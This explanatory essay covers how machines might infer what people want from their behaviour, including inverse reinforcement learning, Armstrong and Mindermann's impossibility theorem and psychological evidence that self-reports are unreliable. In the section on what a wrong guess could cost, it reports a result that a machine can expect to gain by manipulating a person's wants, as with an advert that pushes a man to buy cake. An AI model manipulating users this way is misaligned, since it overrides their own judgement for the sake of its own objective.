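Other kinds of error can be informative too. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated drivers joining a busy lane, some of whom cared more about speed than others. Drivers who planned far ahead merged in the same way whatever they wanted. Among those who planned only a short way ahead, the ones who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake the car in front, and the others merged. The machine had to infer which of four possible reward functions a driver had. Watching a far-sighted driver gave it almost no information, while watching a short-sighted one gave it about as much as ruling out two of the four.

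Chan and colleagues tested eight kinds of error in small, randomly generated environments. For seven of them, the machine learned more with at least one strength of error than it did from a faultless person. This advantage depends on the machine having an accurate model of the kind of error the person makes and how strong it is.

When the machine wrongly assumed that people's errors were random, its conclusions could be worse than if it had never observed the person. For example, a short-sighted walker might take a small reward nearby because she cannot see a larger one further off, and the machine would infer that the small one is nearly as good. Assuming the right kind of error but the wrong strength was often still much better than assuming randomness. This suggests that even a rough model of someone's short-sightedness is useful, at least in simulation.

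### When the model of error is wrong

Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans discussed the general problem, known as misspecification, in a February 2017 post. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), which cites the post, deals with machines that are wrong about the options a person had, such as a robot that misreads a gentle push from a weak arm. Since then, theorists have worked out how much error different methods can tolerate.

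*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proved that a method that assumes faultless choices tolerates no departure from that assumption. The Boltzmann assumption tolerates more. If the machine needs only the best course of action, this assumption gives the right answer for anyone who chooses the best action more often than any other, whatever pattern her mistakes follow. That condition excludes the daily smoker, who most often makes the choice she regrets. If the machine needs to rank every course of action, it can safely be wrong only about β.

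None of the standard methods tolerates a wrong discount factor (γ). Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a tiny error in γ removes any guarantee that the inferred reward function will resemble the true one. The cause is reward shaping. Suppose a reward function gives 9 points for reaching the bakery corner and takes away 10 one step later. If γ is 0.9, the later loss counts as 9 at the corner, so the points cancel and do not affect behaviour. A machine that assumes a γ of 0.9 therefore cannot tell from behaviour whether the reward function includes them.

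If the person's γ is really 0.91, the points leave a remainder of −0.1. That would hardly matter, but the machine also has no evidence about the size of the points. If they were a million times larger, the remainder would be −100,000, which would outweigh everything she cares about. An algorithm that prefers small rewards, as Ng and Russell's did, would be unlikely to choose such a reward function. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out some candidates in advance might avoid the worst cases, but only if the true reward function is not among those ruled out.

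Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, were more hopeful. They too proved that a small error in the model can lead to a very large error in the reward, but their example requires the person's errors to fall on exactly the actions that the machine observes. They then ruled out such cases by assuming, roughly, that if a reward changes steadily in one direction, an action that has become less attractive does not become more attractive again. Under this assumption, and if only one reward function fits the data, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model.

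In one study, ten people played Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The machine had to infer from the steering where the pad was. The players allowed too little for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The machine's estimates were worst when it assumed near-perfect pilots, and they steadily improved as the researchers made its model more like the real players.

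This is some of the best evidence that better models of error help, because real people made the mistakes and the researchers knew what the players were aiming for. But the machine had to infer only one number. Skalse and Abate object that in most real cases many reward functions fit the data equally well, and that Hong and colleagues do not show when their extra assumption holds. Modest errors will probably do little harm in a film recommender, where the user can skip a bad suggestion. A machine that makes decisions its owner cannot reverse would need a stronger guarantee than anyone has proved.

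### Learning the errors from data

A machine might learn people's biases instead of relying on psychologists to list them. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this using the behaviour of simulated people across a range of similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's team concluded that it was difficult without some prior knowledge. Chan and colleagues add that the gain over assuming random error was very small. Shah's team attributed this partly to their neural network, which planned less reliably than an exact method. A better network would still need prior knowledge, because there is a proof that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from their mistakes.

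Recent work mostly takes one half of the problem as given. Banerjee and colleagues assume they know what people want and infer the errors. Kim and colleagues rely on stated limits to how far each demonstrator falls short, so they do not need to explain why people go wrong. They prove that, for some sets of demonstrations, their method gets arbitrarily close to reward functions that favour the best behaviour, while two standard methods, one using maximum entropy and one ranking the demonstrators, stay wrong by a fixed amount. Methods that look for the reward function most likely to have produced the data tend to give high rewards to whatever people do often, as happened with the cyclist's hill.

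Testing these methods on everyday behaviour is difficult because, as Chan and colleagues point out, researchers do not know people's true reward functions. They could compare what the machine infers with what people say they want, but people's answers may also contain errors.

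## Can behaviour alone separate wants from mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer cannot work out from behaviour alone which actions reflect what people want and which are mistakes. They assume the observer already knows what a person would do in every possible situation, so it would learn nothing by watching for longer. It only has to split this policy into a reward function and a planner.

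There are too many ways to do this. Suppose a man eats cake every night when he could have fruit.

| Explanation | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| He loves cake and plans well | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward |
| He hates cake and plans perversely | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest reward |
| He wants nothing and acts from habit | 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever the rewards |

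His friends would probably say, more realistically, that he likes cake, cares more about his health, and gives in when he is tired. All of these explanations predict that he will eat cake tomorrow. But someone who does his shopping should buy more cake if he loves it, and stop buying it if he hates it or is trying to look after his health.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed policy. Such a planner, like the man's habit, fits every reward function, including one that values only collecting stamps. His behaviour does narrow down the planner slightly, by ruling out any that could never have produced it, such as one that always takes fruit.

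Hearing what the man says does not resolve the ambiguity. A policy covers everything he would do, including what he would say, so if he says every night that he ought to stop, the observer has to explain that statement too. He may mean it, or he may enjoy saying it. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that facts about how things are cannot establish how they ought to be without a further premise. Observing people in more environments reduces the ordinary ambiguities in reward functions, but it would not help here because this observer already knows what the man would do in every environment.

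### What a wrong guess could cost

A machine that cannot find the reward function might still try to limit its regret, meaning the reward the person misses because of the machine's choices. Tom Everitt and colleagues showed in 2017 that, whatever a machine does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this result applies to a machine with no information about the planner.

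Suppose a machine serves the man's dessert, and either cake is worth 1 to him and fruit −1, or the reverse. If the machine serves cake every night, he loses nothing if he loves cake and 2 a night if he hates it. If it alternates, he loses an average of 1 a night either way. Whatever mixture it serves, the average losses under the two reward functions add up to 2 a night, so at least one of them must be 1 or more. The same reasoning works for any reward function and its opposite.

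This is a worst case, and the bound does not show how likely it is. A machine could do much better if it had good reason to assume that people rarely seek out what they hate, but that reason would have to come from something other than the man's behaviour.

The ambiguity also applies to behaviour the machine itself has caused. If a manipulative advert gets the man to buy a cake, he may be a rational person who wants cake whenever he sees the advert, or the advert may have overridden his judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine that gives even a small probability to the first explanation can expect to gain by manipulating him. This happens if the wants it can create are very easy to satisfy and satisfying them does him little harm by his original standards.

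### Do simple explanations do better?

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Similar impossibility results in machine learning generally disappear once simpler candidates get more weight. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether the impossibility result for inferring preferences from behaviour would disappear too. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something.

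The explanations in the table are almost as simple as any explanation of the man's behaviour can be. If a planner and reward function fit his behaviour, applying the planner to the reward function generates that behaviour, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The explanations in the table add very little to it, because once a program contains a description of what he does, "1 for whatever he does and 0 for anything else" is a short instruction.

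A realistic explanation seems to need more detail, because it has to specify how strong each of the man's weaknesses is and when it affects him. Dan Ariely and colleagues found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, an effect called anchoring. To explain one shopper fully, the observer would have to specify how much those digits affect him and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanations in the table don't need such detail, because in each one the man either never errs or always makes the worst choice.

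Even if the observer found the realistic explanation, simplicity would not distinguish it from its opposite. The realistic explanation combines the man's true reward function, R, with his true planner, p, including all its lapses. The opposite explanation reverses the sign of every reward, so that he most wants whatever he really most wants to avoid, and uses a planner, −p, that reverses the signs again before planning as p does. Since −p(−R) = p(R), both explanations produce the same behaviour, including the lapses, and the reversed one needs only two more short instructions to describe. A machine that acted on the reversed explanation would try to bring about whatever the man dreads, such as illness or loneliness.

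Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Armstrong and Mindermann considered counting a program's running time as well as its length, but a planner that ignores rewards runs as fast as a program that only produces the behaviour. They also considered requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That would exclude every explanation in the table, but it should still allow mixtures of them, such as one in which a man acts from habit on weekdays and loves cake at weekends.

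### Weak points in the argument

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the man's true planner and reward function, while every other explanation takes thousands of pages. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this by considering only "reasonable" languages, in which few extra symbols are needed to turn any explanation into one of those in the table, or into its own reverse. They argue that ordinary programming languages qualify, since picking the best option takes only a short loop. But they don't specify how many symbols count as "few", only that the number should be "intuitively low enough".

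In the usual way of weighting explanations by simplicity, each extra binary digit halves an explanation's weight, so ten extra digits make it about a thousand times less likely at the outset. In the published reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, a referee objected that the number of explanations at least as simple as those in the submitted version could grow exponentially with the number of extra digits allowed. The referee asked for an upper limit, but the final version does not give one. However, the wrong explanation need not be the longer one. Reversing the reversed explanation gives back the original, so in some languages the reversed one will be shorter.

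The idea of a realistic or "reasonable" explanation is also informal. Armstrong and Mindermann mean one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, and they accept that defining it precisely would probably solve the whole problem. They therefore only conjecture that such explanations are more complex than the ones in the table. They support this with evidence that these judgements vary. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

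Such evidence suggests that a realistic explanation of the man would be complicated, but it does not show that the explanation would be more complicated than the shortest program that generates his behaviour. If that program works by feeding his real wants into his real planner, which nobody has shown or ruled out, the realistic explanation would be as simple as any other.

Another referee objected that the paper contains no experiments with people, and that existing methods perform well enough without recovering the true reward. The second point is fair if the machine only has to match an expert, but not if it has to correct someone's mistakes. None of these objections affects the theorem that any reward function fits any behaviour, because the theorem does not involve simplicity.

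### Unlimited data and computing power

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion by argument rather than proof. In his "easy goal inference problem", a machine has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thinks this problem is wide open.

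A perfectly accurate model of a man who eats cake every night would only reproduce that behaviour. To do better, a machine needs a model of his mistakes. Christiano writes that "the error model isn't an afterthought", and he doubts that writing one down would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. A machine also can't learn an error model just by improving its predictions.

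Asking what the human brain is built to achieve would not help. The most likely answer is reproduction, and few people would want a machine to maximise the number of their descendants. Christiano suspects progress in cognitive science may show that the question was never well defined.

He makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of error is about right. Designing a city or running a company is not such a task. One reader of his post suggested that when a machine is unsure what someone wants, it should protect that person's ability to act for themselves. That may be a good rule, but a machine could not derive it from the person's behaviour.

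### The same choices in a different world

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem remains even when the observer knows a lot about how someone decides. In the paper's model, a user repeatedly chooses among several options, learns how often each one succeeds, and increasingly favours those that seem best. The observer knows how the user learns and chooses, and sees every choice but not the outcomes. It must infer whether the user perceives those outcomes accurately.

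Suppose an option really succeeds with probability μ. The user recognises a success with probability u, and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. The option will then seem to succeed with probability

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Suppose the man buys his cakes from two bakeries. He recognises every good cake (u = 1) but mistakes 40% of the bad ones for good ones (v = 0.4).

| In every 100 cakes | Old bakery | New bakery |
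|---|---|---|
| Really good | 50 | 80 |
| Bad, but he thinks they are good | 0.4 × 50 = 20 | 0.4 × 20 = 8 |
| Good in his opinion | 70 | 88 |

A second man has accurate taste, and his two bakeries actually produce good cakes 70% and 88% of the time. If the two men start with the same opinions, one is as likely as the other to choose a given bakery on his first visit and to leave pleased. Their opinions therefore change in the same way, and the same is true of every later visit. An observer who sees only which bakery each man visits can never tell them apart. Biechy and colleagues checked this in simulations of up to 800 choices. Three ways of classifying users, including an estimate of the best possible one, were right about half the time.

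This bias does little harm, because the man still comes to prefer the better bakery. It would be worse if he recognised only 30% of good cakes and mistook 80% of bad ones for good. He would then judge 55% of the old bakery's cakes to be good and 40% of the new one's, so he would settle on the old one. His visits would look exactly like those of an accurate judge whose old bakery really was better, so a friend who saw only the visits would not know whether to send him to the new bakery across town.

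The users in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' study make fewer mistakes as they learn, but a fixed bias of this kind persists. The result depends on hiding the outcomes from the observer. In the simulations, an observer who could see them learned to distinguish the two kinds of user. A navigation app can measure how long a journey took, so it is better placed to make this distinction than a film recommender, which cannot check whether an evening was well spent.

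Behaviour may not reveal a planner's beliefs, even when the planner makes no mistakes and its aim is known. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies this problem in AI systems. In one example, a medical system knows exactly how well two treatments work in ordinary patients, and observers want to predict which it will recommend for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. The system might expect the first treatment to succeed in 20% of these patients and the second in 80%, or the first in 80% and the second in 40%. Both sets of beliefs fit everything it has seen and done, so observers cannot tell from its record which treatment it would choose. The paper also proves that a record can rule out some choices if it contains enough cases like the new one.

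### Making things fail on purpose

An observer who can intervene may be able to detect a user's bias. Biechy and colleagues show this for confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. In their model, the more confident a user is in an option, the more likely he is to see its failures as successes, so he can get stuck with a poor option permanently. In one simulation, 4,000 users began with a favourable opinion of an option that succeeded half the time, while another succeeded 80% of the time. Of these users, 1,824 got stuck with the poorer option. After 1,000 choices, the average user's regret was 17 times that of an unbiased user.

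To expose the bias, the observer makes the user's favourite option fail every time. Suppose an unbiased user and a strongly biased one both start out as if they had seen the option succeed in five of six tries. After 16 forced failures, the unbiased user estimates its success rate at 5 in 22, or 23%, and switches to another option. The biased user counts those failures as successes, so he estimates 21 in 22, or 95%, and keeps choosing it.

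In simulations with these starting opinions, 16 forced failures were enough to separate the two groups reliably, though the mathematical guarantee requires 260. A gentler version of the test lets the user decide whether to choose the option, and makes it fail whenever he does. This version took 27 rounds, but an unbiased user experienced only about 10 failures on average.

However, the simulated bias was so extreme that the biased user would notice fewer than one failure in 3,000. As the bias weakens, the two groups behave more alike, and for some weaker biases 600 rounds were not enough to tell them apart.

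The test can also fail completely when the bias is fixed. Someone who overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success (v = 0) sees a forced failure exactly as an unbiased person does, so the test cannot detect the bias. But if the old bakery sold only bad cakes, the customer with v = 0.4 would think four in ten were good, while an accurate judge would think none were. In principle an observer could detect this difference, but Biechy and colleagues did not work out a test or how long one would take. Both men might switch to the new bakery, leaving the observer little to compare. Whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching is also an open question.

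Testing a real customer this way would mean selling him 16 bad cakes in a row. Biechy and colleagues accept that this would be far too disruptive, and that users would become frustrated, lose trust or leave. They think designers should never fabricate outcomes and should run only low-stakes tests with the user's consent. But a user who knows some failures are staged has good reason to ignore them, and would then look biased. Someone may also stick with an option because they are right about it. Nobody has yet tried the method on people.

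### How do people manage it?

People constantly judge what others want and when they have made a mistake, and these judgements often agree. If a man puts salt in his coffee and pulls a face, nobody concludes that he likes salty coffee. The theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. These "normative assumptions", as they call them, concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

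Armstrong's posts on *Normative assumptions* describe how a normative assumption would enter a machine's calculations. Suppose the machine gives even odds to two explanations of the cake eater, that he loves cake and that he wants to be healthy but keeps giving in. If both predict exactly the same behaviour, including the sighs, no observation will change those odds. Now suppose its designers program it to multiply the odds of a mistake by four whenever someone expresses regret. After one sigh, the machine assigns an 80% probability to the explanation that he is giving in. The designers have to choose the factor of four themselves because it can't be inferred from his behaviour.

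Many methods already rely on premises like this. Evans and colleagues treated giving in to temptation as a departure from what a person wants. Rawat and Rust describe a study of tennis in which economists assumed that players want to win their service games. Both premises are sensible, but the researchers supplied them rather than inferring them from behaviour.

People agree about one another because they share assumptions, but their agreement does not show that they are right. Two friends who both think that nobody could really want cake every night will agree that the man is weak-willed, even if he isn't. Armstrong also expects that different people and cultures would judge the harder cases very differently. Shared assumptions are probably good enough for recognising plain slips like the salted coffee, but they are less reliable for judging whether a man who works every weekend is ambitious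 or unable to stop.

### Where could a machine get these assumptions?

One possible way to separate wants from mistakes is to look at what is going on inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who has a very strong hand and calls her opponent's confident bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to lose to flatter her opponent, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. She makes the same call whether she wants to win or lose.

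If we could read her reasoning as a computer program, we could check whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from his manner. But we would need to know which parts of the program represent cards and which represent wants, and the parts of a brain are not labelled. In a later talk, Armstrong showed that someone could erase the labels from a complete diagram of a simple agent, swap "knowledge" and "preferences", and still have a description that fits.

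Programmers can also supply the assumptions themselves, often without noticing. In Armstrong's example, a clickbait filter removes an article that the programmer thinks is obviously not clickbait. The programmer fixes the "bug", but uses their own values to decide that it is one. This works tolerably well because people's values are often similar. It is riskier when the users are unlike the programmers, as very old or severely disabled people usually are.

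Designers could instead collect judgements from many people. Research described by the University of Toronto found that machines can apply norms better when people label the training data with value judgements rather than facts. To teach a machine about mistakes, people would have to label both what happened and which actions were mistakes. The machine would then learn the labellers' assumptions, including any wrong ones.

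Language models are trained on a great deal of text in which people explain one another's behaviour. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) proposes using them to list the options a person was choosing between, but the list does not show which choices were mistakes.

Language models may also have learned people's tendency to assume that others are rational. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, found that the models' predictions of people's choices were too close to expected value theory, in which people multiply each pay-off by its probability and take the option with the highest total. The inferences that models and people drew from someone else's decisions were also highly correlated. A machine that used a language model's assumptions would therefore probably interpret behaviour much as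 people do, and would sometimes treat a mistake as evidence of a want.

Psychologists have spent decades cataloguing such mistakes, and Armstrong hopes that machines will eventually use their findings. At the time of his talk, he thought that a machine would first need enough assumptions to make sense of a statement such as "this is a bias". He guessed that the first 2% of the work might be the hardest. A machine that used the findings would still be relying on psychologists' own judgements about what is rational.

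The remaining source of information is the person whose wants are in question. Armstrong suggests treating expressions of regret as evidence of a mistake, and asking people which of their regrets are genuine. He warns that a machine relying on regret alone might only learn to minimise regret, which it could do by keeping the person away from anything they might later regret. Asking also assumes that people know what they want and report it accurately, an assumption psychologists can at least test.

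## Do people know and report what they want?

Asking people what they want helps a machine only if their answers are reliable. Psychologists have tested this by comparing people's answers with facts the researchers already knew, such as what had influenced a choice or which option someone had just picked.

### Explaining a choice

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment, presented as a consumer survey, in which they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and when asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

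People also credited influences that had no effect. In another of the studies, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving they found the scene, but 86% of those who had read the passage said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect. This suggests that the readers relied on a general idea of what moves people rather than observing their own reactions.

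If so, an onlooker could explain someone's choice about as well as the person who made it, and a machine would lose little by not asking for reasons. Other psychologists tried to test this by comparing people's explanations with outsiders' guesses. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, say this research stalled, partly because the accuracy of a report does not show whether the person used introspection to produce it.

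Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. They also accepted that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that people might report accurately in other circumstances.

Critics have objected that identical stockings gave people nothing to report. A commentary published with *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) says the shoppers chose under "degraded conditions", because they had no reason in mind for introspection to find. A shopper might work along the row from the left, switching to the next pair whenever it seemed no worse than the one she held, and so finish with the pair on the right. She could then truthfully say that she had compared the stockings for quality, without knowing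 that starting from the left had determined her choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related point that sceptics confuse the process of deciding, which people can introspect on, with the causes of that process.

Newell and Shanks argue that researchers have exaggerated unconscious influences on decisions, and that many studies measure awareness badly. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept the criticism of the measures but think Newell and Shanks understate the remaining evidence for unconscious influences.

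For a machine, it matters whether people are wrong about what they want or only about why. Suppose a cyclist says she prefers the flat road because it is quiet, when she really dislikes the other road's hill. Her answer is good enough to choose between the roads today. But if the flat road becomes noisy, a machine that relied on her explanation would send her over the hill. Reasons are most useful when circumstances change, so that is also when a wrong reason does the most damage. People may also be unsure of what they want. Wilson and Dunn, in *Self-Knowledge*, include attitudes among the parts of the mind that can be inaccessible to consciousness.

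### Defending a choice nobody made

People can even be wrong about which option they chose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and, on some trials, asked them to explain their choice. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

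People noticed only 46 of these 354 switches (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when counting those they reported noticing afterwards. They noticed more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but no more often when the two faces were less alike. The researchers call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

People's explanations for switched faces were as detailed, emotional and confident as those for their real choices. Some people praised a feature that only the substituted face had. A few gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the photo they were holding looked solemn. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards showed people had not simply been afraid to say something odd had happened.

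Johansson and colleagues found much the same in their 2006 study, in which 80 people detected 27.5% of the switches. The experimenter encouraged some of them to talk for up to a minute, in case longer explanations revealed more, but the wording still differed very little between real and switched choices. *Choice Blindness* (2006), a thesis from the same university, describes a supermarket experiment in which shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, picked one, and then sampled it again after a secret switch. They noticed no more than a third of the switches. All three studies come from the same research group, but the effect does not seem to be limited to photographs.

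People in these experiments may have slightly preferred one face when they pointed and then forgotten which it was, so the results do not show that they had no preference. But someone who sincerely defends a choice she never made could also defend a purchase she made by mistake. This is a problem for Armstrong's suggestion that machines ask people which of their regrets are genuine, because people who don't recognise a mistake will not regret it.

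Asking people for reasons may also change their preferences, so a system that only needs to identify what they prefer should probably not ask why. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* discusses why people might choose jam less well after analysing why they like it. They may give too much weight to qualities that are easy to describe, such as chunkiness, and too little to whatever they first responded to.

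### Preferences that depend on the question

In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people could rank the same two bets in opposite orders, depending on how the researchers asked. One bet offered a good chance of a moderate prize, and the other a small chance of a large one. The figures below are invented but show the typical pattern.

| | Safer bet | Riskier bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 80% | 20% |
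| Prize | £10 | £40 |
| Average winnings | £8 | £8 |
| Which she chooses | Yes | No |
| What she says each is worth | £7 | £10 |

She chooses the safer bet but puts a higher price on the riskier one. If she acted on both her choice and her prices, a dealer could exploit her by swapping her riskier ticket for a safer one, buying the safer one from her for £7, and selling her the riskier one for £10. She would then have the same ticket she started with and £3 less.

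Slovic and others concluded that people often don't have a complete ranking of their options in advance. They construct a preference when they need one, using whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. When choosing, the woman may think mostly about her chance of winning. When naming a price, she may start from the size of the prize. In that case neither answer is her real preference, and a machine that asked in only one way would treat her answer as her preference even though it resulted from how the question was asked.

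Many more people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one than do the opposite. Random slips would seem likely to produce reversals in both directions about equally often, so researchers have usually treated this imbalance as evidence against stable preferences.

### Could random error explain the reversals?

O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that stable preferences can produce the same imbalance. They assume that each bet has a fixed value to a person and that her answers vary randomly around it. Her choices may vary more or less than the prices she gives.

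Suppose a bet is really worth £9 to everyone in a group, and the alternative is £8 for certain. If people's stated prices follow a bell curve around £9 with a standard deviation of £1, 16% will price the bet below £8. If the error in their choices has a standard deviation of £2, 31% will take the £8. If the two errors are unrelated, the four combinations are as follows.

| | Prices the bet above £8 | Prices the bet below £8 |
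|---|---|---|
| Takes the bet | 58% | 11% |
| Takes the £8 | 26% | 5% |

More than twice as many people reverse in one direction as in the other. They look more cautious when choosing than when pricing, although each has the same fixed preference throughout.

Earlier researchers tested whether the proportion of people choosing the safer option equalled the proportion whose prices favoured it. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that this test is valid only if choices and prices are equally noisy. If errors and preferences are symmetrically distributed and unrelated to each other, stable preferences require only that both proportions be above 50% or both be below it. Proportions of 16% and 31% are therefore consistent with stable preferences.

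They applied both tests to 323 earlier experiments. In 56% of the experiments, the older test found people significantly more cautious when choosing, but the new one rejected stable preferences in only 20%. When they assumed only that each person's errors were symmetric, they could reject stable preferences in just 3%. However, these tests could easily miss a real inconsistency, because a very wide range of results would pass them.

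For a stronger test, the researchers used two recent studies in which the same people had both made choices and given valuations. They divided the data into 84 sets averaging 815 people each. Assuming that preferences and errors followed bell curves, they rejected the hypothesis that average preferences were stable in 77% or 82% of the sets, depending on the statistical method.

Whether people were more cautious when choosing or when valuing depended on the options. When the options were a certain sum and a bet with two possible outcomes, they tended to be more cautious when choosing, but if the bet had three outcomes, they tended to be more cautious when valuing. When they compared two bets, there was no consistent difference. Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants also compared two bets, but unlike participants in these later studies, they priced each bet separately.

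Some of the inconsistency therefore remains after properly accounting for noise, though not in the simple form that earlier researchers described. The stronger result also depends on valuations following a bell curve, and in these studies they were lopsided. O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend collecting both choices and valuations from the same people. A machine could treat the two as separate noisy measurements of one preference. Combining them would reduce random error but not remove a bias that depends on the kind of question.

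### Answers without opinions

People may also answer questions on which they have no opinion. Philip Converse reported in 1964 that when researchers asked the same people the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues had little connection to their earlier ones. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes. People may give them to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant, and even well-informed people give them on questions they have never considered. Adding "I don't know" as an option can change survey results dramatically.

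Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the same problem affects the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or score a model's answers. A second model learns to predict these judgements, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. If some of the judgements are non-attitudes, the second model will learn to predict preferences that nobody has.

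Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response, which they illustrate with 44 cases from the PRISM dataset. In each case, a rater scored the same reply from the same model on different occasions, and the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

| Kind of response | Example, with one rater's scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no preference behind the answer | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
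| Constructed preference: a judgement formed on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact: confusion or careless reading | A reply that only repeated the user's message: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference, though not fully settled | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 |

Four tests have been proposed to distinguish the kinds of answers people give when asked what they want. Asking the same question later can expose a non-attitude (an answer from someone with no real opinion), and rewording it can expose a constructed preference (one formed while answering). Changing the order of the options can expose careless answers. Comparing answers to different questions about the same value shows whether the person has a coherent position on it. None of these tests would catch a rater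 who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the researchers meant "comforting", because her answers would be consistent.

The researchers also relied heavily on their own judgement. If they could not imagine anyone having a preference about the content, they usually classified a large change in score as a non-attitude. Unsurprisingly, all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like were classified this way. If they could see good grounds for both scores, they usually called it a constructed preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that others might classify some cases differently. Since they looked only at inconsistent ratings, the 25 cases out of 44 do not show how common non-attitudes are overall.

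The researchers tested the effect of wording on a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were. In an extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 71% of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other, and 17% were more than 30 points apart.

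### Does removing inconsistent raters help?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent raters from PluriHarms flips the majority label for 18.6% of requests. They simulated panels of five raters, with a score of 50 as the line between harmful and not harmful. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so a panel drawn only from them is stricter.

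However, this analysis measures inconsistency by how much a rater's scores vary across different requests on one theme, such as privacy, not by asking the same question twice. It divides that variation by the variation in the same rater's scores for requests picked at random, and treats a high ratio as inconsistency.

Two raters whose scores vary equally overall might each rate three requests about weapons: a question about history, a question about how a gun works, and a request for help with an attack. One gives all three a 90, perhaps because she objects to the whole subject. The other gives them 5, 40 and 95. The second rater will count as less consistent, although she may have the more carefully considered view.

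The result therefore shows that harm labels can depend heavily on whose ratings developers keep, but it does not show that the raters they removed had no preferences. In the researchers' simulations, keeping only the more consistent half of raters flipped 17 labels, and keeping only the less consistent half flipped 11. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether removing or discounting inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

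### Absent or only weak?

Someone who picks A over B three times out of four is inconsistent, but she may still weakly prefer A. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, she would choose this way if A were worth about 1.1 more to her than B. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training a model on such answers can be reasonable.

In principle, asking the same question repeatedly can distinguish a weak preference from no preference. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a woman picks A over B 75% of the time and that she picks between them at random. If she then picks A eight times out of ten, the observer should be about 87% confident that she has the preference. But few surveys ask anything ten times, and people who remember their earlier answers may repeat them just to seem consistent.

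Inconsistency can also come from strong preferences that conflict. The person who rated the reply about Kanye West 87 one time and 54 another may care strongly about both balance and frankness, and have had a different one in mind each time. She may also have changed her mind between the two ratings, as people sometimes do about moral questions within weeks.

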